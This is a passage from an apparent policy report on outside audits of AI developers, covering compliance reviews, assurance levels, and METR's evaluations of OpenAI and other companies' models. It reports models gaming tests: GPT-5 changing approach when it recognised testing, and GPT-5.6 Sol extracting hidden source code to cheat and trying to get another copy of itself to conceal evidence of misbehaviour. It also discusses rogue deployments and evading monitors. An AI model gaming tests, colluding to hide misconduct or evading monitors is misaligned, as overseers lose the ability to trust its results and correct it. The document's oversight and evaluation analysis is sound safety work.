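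| Company's value | Harm | Value of the check to society | Value to the owners | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 500 | 7.5 | 1.5% |

A company worth as much as Anthropic would bear the full cost of the smaller disaster, so in this respect a high share price makes its owners more careful. The last row corresponds to about ten million deaths if each counts as a loss of $10 million, somewhat less than the figure American agencies use to weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. The owners would bear only 1.5% of that harm, and perhaps less, because victims might be unable to prove which model caused it.

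Even in the first row, $0.5 billion is far more than an audit would cost, so the fee alone would not deter the owners. The larger cost comes from acting on the findings. If halving the risk meant delaying a model and giving up $2 billion in profit, society would still come out $3 billion ahead, but the owners would lose $1.5 billion. They might prefer not to commission the check, especially since a written warning could later help victims prove that the company knew about the danger.

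Private demand can support checks of reliability and security, because customers and owners bear much of the loss from failures and can act on the results of the checks. It will tend to produce too few checks of catastrophic risk, and more of the checks that are unlikely to delay a release.

### Reputation, customers, insurance and fear of regulation

A developer may still buy more checks than this calculation suggests. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety and could lose customers and staff if people stopped believing its claims. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories, who included Nobel laureates, objected among other things that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally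 if its safety measures were inadequate. An independent check could help settle whether its current measures are good enough. But the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, so the criticism evidently did not deter many investors. Reputation is also a weaker incentive when failures are too rare for people to learn from them, and a catastrophe might come without many smaller failures first.

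Customers' requirements may do more to protect the public, because some of the safeguards customers need also protect other people. Controls that stop an intruder from stealing a customer's data can also help prevent the theft of a model, and monitors that catch an agent deleting a customer's files might catch it attacking another company. Customers have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or of how it behaves inside the developer's own research systems.

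Insurance would create more demand for checks if developers had to carry much more of it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require the developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Tomei and colleagues suggest raising more capital through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Both measures could give insurers and investors a reason to demand fuller checks. But Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

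Fear of regulation may be the strongest of these pressures in the short run. Newly elected Democrats in Congress have promised to crack down on the industry, and a developer that already accepts outside checks can argue that it needs fewer new rules. But a developer with this motive needs only enough assurance to persuade lawmakers. A limited check might do that, and the developer could drop it once the threat had passed.

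## Two proposals for checking AI developers against their safety frameworks

The design of an outside check determines whether it does more than satisfy lawmakers. Two proposals describe in detail what a check could involve. Homewood and colleagues propose a review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit that also tests the developer's safety claims and compares its practices with the law and industry best practice. Five researchers, including Homewood and Brundage, worked on both proposals.

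### A compliance review in six decisions

Homewood and colleagues break the design of a compliance review into six decisions and offer three options for each. A company can mix the options, for example by hiring a strong team but publishing little.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluator | An accounting firm and experts in several fields |
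| Information | Governance documents and interviews with executives | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Turn the main promises into specific controls | Use a detailed set of controls |
| Publication | Announce that the review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share details privately |
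| After a failure | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until more key areas comply |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

All three versions rely on one of the "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), which have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information. But Homewood and colleagues rate these firms' knowledge of advanced AI as low. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but in 2025 had never carried out a compliance review. An accounting firm could therefore hire an evaluator as a subcontractor. This would add little to a minimalist review, because tasks such as reading an organisation chart don't require AI expertise.

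The choice of method affects how much a reviewer can test. A control is a specific policy, procedure or technical measure that reduces a risk. For example, Homewood and colleagues describe a company that wants to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. Its controls might include a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release, and the reviewer would test a random selection of such controls. Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each procedure on a five-step maturity scale, but think a compliance review doesn't need this.

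Controls are easier to test than broad promises, but the company, or a firm it hires, usually writes them and could choose ones that are easy to pass. For example, minutes of a quarterly meeting prove that staff met, even if the staff missed an obvious threat. The reviewer should therefore first judge whether the controls together would fulfil the promise.

The design is weakest in how it handles failures. Even in the comprehensive version, the company decides beforehand which areas are important enough for a failure to delay a release or training run, and it can limit the delay to findings it agrees with. A company that did so could avoid any delay by disputing every serious finding, and if it published only a summary, few outsiders would know.

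Timing creates a similar problem, because a company that can choose when to have a review may wait until it expects to pass. If reviews are annual, staff can improve their compliance shortly beforehand. Homewood and colleagues point out that reviews before each major release would take advantage of this tendency, because staff would be most careful when the risk was highest. But companies are likely to resist such reviews, since a bad result could delay the release.

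### Turning a promise into a test

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain classifier guards, which are separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. The guards are among its protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Some trusted users are exempt from the guards, and Anthropic promises access controls for them. If someone untrustworthy got an exemption, Claude might give them help that the guards would otherwise block.

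A reviewer could restate this promise as the objective that only users Anthropic has vetted can use Claude without the guards. Three controls would make the objective testable. The details are illustrative.

1. A named manager approves each exemption in writing before it starts, after checking that the user is trustworthy and has a good reason for it.
2. Each exemption has an end date, and staff remove it within a day of that date.
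3. No account is exempt without an approval.

| Version | Evidence the reviewer would collect | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | The written policy, an interview with the executive in charge, and a signed statement that every exemption has an approval | Anthropic has a policy and someone responsible for it |
| More ambitious | Also approval records and interviews with the staff who grant exemptions | Staff follow the policy for the exemptions on record |
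| Comprehensive | Also a list of exempt accounts from the live system, access logs, and attempts to get past the guards from an ordinary account | Whether any account is exempt without an approval |

Suppose 200 accounts are exempt and nobody approved ten of them, perhaps because an engineer switched off the guards for a test and forgot to switch them back on. The minimalist reviewer would read a sensible policy, receive a signed statement and find nothing wrong. The more ambitious reviewer might miss the ten accounts too. If they start from the approval records, they would see only approved exemptions, and would learn of the other ten only if an employee mentioned them.

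The comprehensive reviewer would start from the live system and look for the matching approvals. A random sample of 25 exempt accounts would have a 75% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 50 would have a 95% chance. Since both lists are electronic, the reviewer could compare all 200 accounts. Sampling would still be useful for slower work, such as judging whether staff had vetted each user properly.

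Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses, from the company's first year under the policy, of the kind that a compliance review should find. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A minimalist reviewer could have learned of them from the company's internal review, if Anthropic had shared it, but would probably not have found any that Anthropic had missed. A more ambitious reviewer could also have read the internal report that disclosed the missing techniques.

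Some parts of a framework cannot become controls. Anthropic describes the items in its safety roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments, so a reviewer could check only whether the grades were fair. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve frameworks, finds that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. This limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises.

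By 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had both committed to outside compliance reviews, in G42's case every year. It is unclear whether any developer had published such a review by December 2026. None from Anthropic or G42 is easy to find, but either company may have had one without publishing it. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new version provides for outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Such a review can test the company's reasoning about risk without showing whether staff followed its procedures.

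### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. They also differ in the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets the auditor inspect all of them. The last column gives Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 forecasts, which for the upper three levels depended on new investment.

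| Level | Duration | Access and methods | Can find | Could still miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access and some internal documents; the auditor's own tests of the model | Obvious dangerous capabilities; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
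| 2: Moderate | Months | Grey-box access, decision records and staff interviews; repeats some of the company's tests | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: High | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; power to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
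| 4: Very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027 |

The ten unapproved accounts show how the levels differ. A Level 1 auditor would test the model with its safeguards on and off, but would mostly take the company's word for who is exempt. A Level 2 auditor would examine a sample of exemption decisions and ask staff how they make them in practice. This might well expose an honest mistake, but a company that wanted to hide the accounts could leave them off the list it handed over. A Level 3 auditor would watch the live system, so the company would have to tamper with the monitoring to hide them. A Level 4 auditor would also test the monitoring.

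At the higher levels of assurance, auditors would look for secret training runs by comparing how much computing a company's chips could have done with how much its reported work required. A large unexplained gap might indicate an undisclosed run. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is technically hard to do well.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate that Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. At Level 3, the money would have to come from someone other than the audited company, which would remove one of the incentives that led auditors in Gujarat to invent readings. Level 4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified. They think it may eventually be necessary if the United States and China agree on safety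 standards and neither trusts the other to keep to them.

Level 1 is called "limited assurance", but accountants use the term differently. An accountant giving limited assurance mostly asks questions and compares figures, whereas a Level 1 auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities and tries to break the model's safeguards. Both rely heavily on the company's statements and word their conclusions negatively. Brundage and colleagues' example of a Level 2 conclusion is already positive, with the auditor confirming that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

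The scales also measure different things. Accountants can give limited or reasonable assurance on a claim of any size, so the level describes only how thoroughly they checked it. The AI Assurance Levels rise with both the thoroughness of the audit and the share of the company it covers. An auditor could establish almost beyond doubt that a filter blocks 98% of a fixed set of prompts, and the audit would still be Level 1 because it covered so little else. A reader who sees "limited assurance" in an AI report therefore needs to know which scale the auditor used.

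### How a sound test of one part can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company because a correct finding about one part of it can give a false picture of the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine the wrong model, because a developer has many at once, including unfinished versions, research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The public model is often the easiest to examine and may be the best behaved. A clean report on it would be accurate but reveal little about a more capable model that only employees can use.

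Settings may also change after the audit. A developer can give the same model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. If the audited model could only answer questions and the developer later let it run code, the report would no longer describe the product. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes materially, but the industry has not agreed on how large a material change must be.

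Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but help with it when software breaks the task into harmless-looking steps. Adding a second safeguard can also provide less protection than it seems to. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If both filters fail on the same requests, 10% get through, and testing each filter separately would not reveal the difference. Testing parts separately can also overstate the risk, because strong safeguards can make a model with dangerous capabilities fairly safe to use.

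Finally, an auditor may test a company's well-protected public service but miss a weakness in the systems that store its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading developers have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

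To avoid these errors, auditors would have to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together, and check the fast-changing parts more often. An annual review may be enough for the safety culture, but a new release or a serious incident should lead to a fresh review, and software would have to monitor the settings continuously.

A compliance review covers the company's procedures, so it is less likely to be limited to a single model. But its scope depends on the safety framework. If the framework doesn't cover a research model that only employees use, the company can comply fully without anyone outside the company checking that model.

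### When developers see a need for outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, takes a narrower view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper covers outside assessment of models and their safeguards, but not wider audits or checks of compliance with regulations. It describes three uses for these assessments.

In confirmation, an assessor checks the developer's own work, which might involve repeating some of its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusion. For example, the assessor might ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to carry out real attacks or only skill at puzzles. In a robustness assessment, the assessors choose their own methods, which can include attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. Supplementation means bringing in expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists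 who help design a test. This can improve the developer's tests, but it gives outsiders no independent conclusion to rely on.

The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model whose capabilities are far below the thresholds at which it could help cause severe harm. A model near or above a threshold might also need a robustness assessment. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on the developer's own estimate of the model's capabilities. If the developer's tests missed a dangerous capability, the model would get only confirmation when it also needed a robustness assessment. The Forum's advice on repeating tests reduces this risk somewhat because it prioritizes surprising results and those close to a threshold.

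Each method also has limits. Someone who reviews methods can't catch mistakes in how staff ran the tests, and someone who reviews the overall argument sees how the safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice. The results of attacking the safeguards depend on the testers' skill. The Forum therefore encourages developers to combine methods, but it lets them decide when to bring in outsiders and how much those outsiders examine.

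### How much access evaluators need

The quality of outside tests is limited by the access testers have. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three levels of access.

| Access level | Model | Information | Time |
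|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and the model's written reasoning | Basic facts about training and internal tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| 2 | Grey-box, including further training by the evaluator | Also test methods and detailed settings | At least 20 working days |
| 3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 working days |

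Grey-box access helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it:

chance of missing it = (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

A model generates text one small piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can multiply the ones for each piece of the dangerous answer to find the chance of that answer without waiting for it to appear. But the evaluator has to specify the exact wording, and there may be thousands of ways to word the answer.

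Letting evaluators train the model further can expose abilities that its safety training has hidden. With white-box access, evaluators can also look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have found white-box methods useful on models with public weights, but that outside evaluators had not tried them on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

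One kind of access can't fully replace another. More documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them, and even complete training data may not reveal a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Time has often been the tightest limit. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is less time than even the first level requires. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide the second level of access because, in their view, it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain.

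These access levels roughly match the model access in the first three AI Assurance Levels, but they describe only what an evaluator can do. An evaluator with white-box access who ran a few standard tests would provide little assurance.

### Cost, leaks, scarce reviewers and box-ticking

Cost is a weak objection from the largest developers, since even several million dollars a year is small for a company like Anthropic. It is more serious for small developers, because some of the cost is the same however narrow the review. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with the reviewers, and that companies find and fix what problems they can before the reviewers arrive. Many developers may not be ready to check themselves in this way. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

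Deeper checks carry a greater risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. This is weak evidence about reviewers, because the third parties could be suppliers of any kind. In AI specifically, Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that evaluators who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another.

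The proposals answer concerns about confidentiality by pointing to banks and other industries, which already show secrets to outsiders under strict controls. Reviewers can read documents in a guarded room, on equipment that records every file they open. They can also test a model while its weights stay on the developer's own servers. More advanced tools would let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had tried one by January 2026, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The older methods are therefore enough for most compliance reviews, but the deepest audits depend partly on the newer tools, which still need work.

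The shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, with extra training for academic researchers. They also propose teams in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for specialists from several organisations. Many of the best specialists own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. This makes more specialists available but leaves the teams somewhat less independent. The paper also warns that demanding more audits than the field can deliver would encourage auditors to do less thorough work.

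More money and staff would do least to answer the objection that reviews become box-ticking. Once a company knows exactly what a reviewer will check, it can work towards passing the check instead of reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues would fix an audit's goals but let its methods change, so that auditors could choose their own tests and widen the audit when they find something worrying. A minimalist compliance review gives the reviewer almost none of this freedom. More specific controls help only if the reviewer can also run tests the company did not expect, such as querying the live system for every exempt account.

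## Outside checks on OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5 models

OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 in the same week of August 2025, and METR checked some of the company's safety claims about each. For gpt-oss, METR reviewed how OpenAI had designed its tests but did not repeat them. For GPT-5, METR ran its own tests and asked OpenAI to confirm in writing what those tests could not show. Newer models surpassed both long ago, but METR has since asked four developers similar questions.

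### Why METR did not repeat the gpt-oss tests

gpt-oss is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and modify it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that once the model is public, the company can't add safeguards to other people's copies or take the copies back. OpenAI therefore wanted to know what an attacker could turn the model into. Its main question was whether a malicious actor could train gpt-oss further until it reached the "High" threshold of the Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

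OpenAI's researchers made altered copies of gpt-oss and tested them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. On average, the altered copies scored below o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either, and OpenAI released it.

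The cybersecurity results now look dated. In 2025 every model Wallace and colleagues tested failed their hardest exercises without hints. By September 2026 OpenAI believed that Astra had reached Critical, the threshold above High.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI chose a review because the tests needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have, so OpenAI thought outsiders would contribute more by looking for weaknesses in its method. That is a fair reason not to repeat the whole exercise, but a weaker one for not repeating the less demanding part, since an outsider could have tested the altered copies on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI did some of this testing with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the altered model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests.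 Because the two organisations ran those tests together, the results were not fully independent.

### What METR saw and recommended

OpenAI kept the scope of METR's review narrow. It accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk and would either bring out more of the model's dangerous capabilities or add new tests. OpenAI's staff also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data they could obtain, which ruled out recommending a three-month laboratory study, for example. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

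METR and the other reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. They then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from another OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI experimented on gpt-oss afterwards, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account. METR therefore had a chance to improve the final tests, but could judge them only from what OpenAI later published or told it.

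METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table shows how many it thinks OpenAI implemented.

| Subject | Urgent | All |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Ways to reduce the risk | – | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. The extra one may be the sixth urgent one, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI turned down most of the suggestions for additional tests, perhaps because new tests are hard to build in 14 days.

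One change from the methodology review concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. METR wanted more checks on whether the test's results were sound. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran it on every model. METR also asked for figures separating the questions a model refused to answer from those it could not answer, and OpenAI published several graphs on this.

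### What counts as "High"

OpenAI only partly met one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, with reasons for them. The exact rule matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. That means o3 had reached High if three tests are enough, but not if a model has to beat the experts on all four. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss rests largely on a comparison with o3, so if OpenAI misjudged o3, it may have misjudged gpt-oss too.

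OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers threats and safeguards as well as test results. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before it sees the results. Setting thresholds in advance is a useful precaution because staff who already know a model's score might be tempted to change them. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them, so METR could not tell how well the precaution worked.

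OpenAI had not asked METR to judge whether the thresholds were right, and a review of the method could not have settled that. For example, the expert baseline on ProtocolQA is 54%. If a model scores 50%, a reviewer can help OpenAI make sure that the score is accurate and reflects the model's full ability. Finding out how much a model with that score would help a novice in a real laboratory would require experiments with people. Someone would then still have to decide how much help is too much, which is a question for an adequacy review.

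OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 shows how much the company leaves to judgement. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI could add safeguards in response because GPT-5 runs on its own servers, but it could not have enforced them on downloaded copies of gpt-oss. A High rating would therefore have been a much bigger obstacle to releasing gpt-oss.

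METR published its account in October 2025, more than two months after the release, and needed OpenAI's approval to do so under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria, so readers know less about that recommendation than about any other, although it was the one METR and OpenAI disagreed on most.

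Excerpts that OpenAI has published from its contracts with outside assessors contain similar restrictions. They treat the contract's terms and the assessor's work for the company as confidential, and require written approval before the assessor publishes any research from that work. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and says payment never depends on what they find.

If OpenAI had misreported the test scores, another organisation could have found out by repeating the tests, because the weights of gpt-oss are public. But this would take a lot of money and skill, and by then nobody could withdraw the model. A false statement about when OpenAI set its internal thresholds would be much harder to expose, since probably only its employees have seen the records.

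### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 before its release. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to seriously mislead them about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive outside human control. METR mainly measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled human takes, that the model succeeds at half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 15 minutes, which METR considered far too short for the model to pose these dangers.

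A low score is reassuring only if the model was doing its best. METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning GPT-5 wrote as it worked. An automated monitor found no clear evidence of it in 789 test runs, but METR's staff noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised it was being tested and changed its approach. The written reasoning would be weak evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of it, and METR could not independently check the training.

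METR therefore sent OpenAI a list of questions, which METR called an assurance checklist. The table's first two columns follow the summary in OpenAI's system card, and the third gives the reason each assumption mattered.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's statement, in summary | If the statement was false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no incentive to hide relevant information | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities or directly train the model to hide bad reasoning | Innocent-looking reasoning would prove little |
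| GPT-5 was not much better than earlier models at deceiving testers | Its abilities fit the growth in training, and its reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR would assume | GPT-5 might deceive METR without leaving signs |
| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results | OpenAI knew of no contrary evidence and no technique that would drastically improve performance | METR's scores might be far too low |

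These answers are what accountants call written representations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says they increased its confidence that its results were not misleading. But they also limited how confident METR could be:

confidence in the conclusion = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the chance that all the statements are true, *a* is METR's confidence in its conclusion if they are, and *b* is its confidence if at least one is false. Suppose *q* is 95%, *a* is 98% and *b* is 50%. METR should then be 95.6% confident in its conclusion. Even if it tested the model so thoroughly that *a* reached 100%, its confidence would rise only to 97.5%. To be more confident than that, it would have to check the statements themselves.

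METR did not publish the answers in full. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote in a forum comment that it had removed further details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. But the exact wording can matter a great deal. "No known evidence" might mean that OpenAI had asked every relevant team, or only that the person answering did not know of any, and readers of the summary can't tell which.

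METR might have noticed some false answers on its own. A score far below the trend would have looked suspicious, and after the release, outside programmers might have found a technique that made GPT-5 much more capable. A false statement about training could have stayed hidden unless an employee spoke up or someone examined the training records. So could an honest mistake, because the staff who answered METR might not have known that something had gone wrong in training.

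METR used the checklist again in late 2025, with Anthropic and for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the OpenAI model, it added a question about whether the model had unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety work inside the company. METR said it had not independently verified OpenAI's answers and assumed they were true. It estimated that OpenAI's models would probably have time horizons below 20 hours for the next six months, unless progress sped up unexpectedly.

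### Questions for four developers

A check just before release comes too late for some risks. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can cause harm inside the company or after being stolen. In 2026 METR therefore began assessing companies' internal use of AI, independently of any release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard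 to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

METR could test some of the companies' answers better than it had tested OpenAI's answers about GPT-5. It concluded that reading the models' reasoning would probably help to catch misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), this conclusion rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR had to take their word for this, but it also tested whether the models needed written reasoning by measuring how well they did on four benchmarks without it. If they had done just as well, monitors that read the reasoning could have missed a great deal.

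With four participants, METR could also compare answers and ask about any that looked odd, though this would not expose an omission that all four shared. Testing a company's monitors might reveal a false answer about how well they work, but for this report METR did that from inside only one company, Anthropic.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public details could appear in the public report, but had no right to approve the report itself. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than it had with gpt-oss or GPT-5, when OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

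The companies still had a lot of control over what the public learned. Each could remove or anonymise information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few removals and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant.

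A company could also leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, until it approved the use of its information. This was probably the most serious weakness, because a company with alarming answers has the most reason to leave. It doesn't affect the conclusions about the four named companies, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and withdrew. METR could solve the problem next time by naming all the participants at the start.

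### More access and less certainty with GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting the model up with OpenAI's own coding software. OpenAI also updated its answers to key questions from the Frontier Risk Report. METR still could not measure the model's abilities reliably, because the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

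To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple version is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person would need for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes a *k* of 0.82, which fits METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

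| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 26% |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 62% |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – | More than 83% |

All three treatments have drawbacks. Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which would have been the most informative. METR had few such tasks to begin with; The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

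Whether to count cheats as successes had mattered much less a few months earlier. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. At the time, METR expected OpenAI's models to stay below 20 hours until the spring of 2026. In June, METR could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was above or below 20 hours.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Since its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than it had to GPT-5, but its conclusion about the newer model's abilities depended more on figures from OpenAI, and it had no reliable result of its own to check them against.

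METR had better evidence about the model's behaviour. It had observed the cheating directly, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, but METR would have had no obvious way to discover any that OpenAI left out. It also warned that a future model with fewer known incidents might simply have learned to evade the monitors. An ordinary evaluation before release could not rule this out, it said, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

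OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By October 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had gone further than a questionnaire allows and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR says they found several new ones.

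## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

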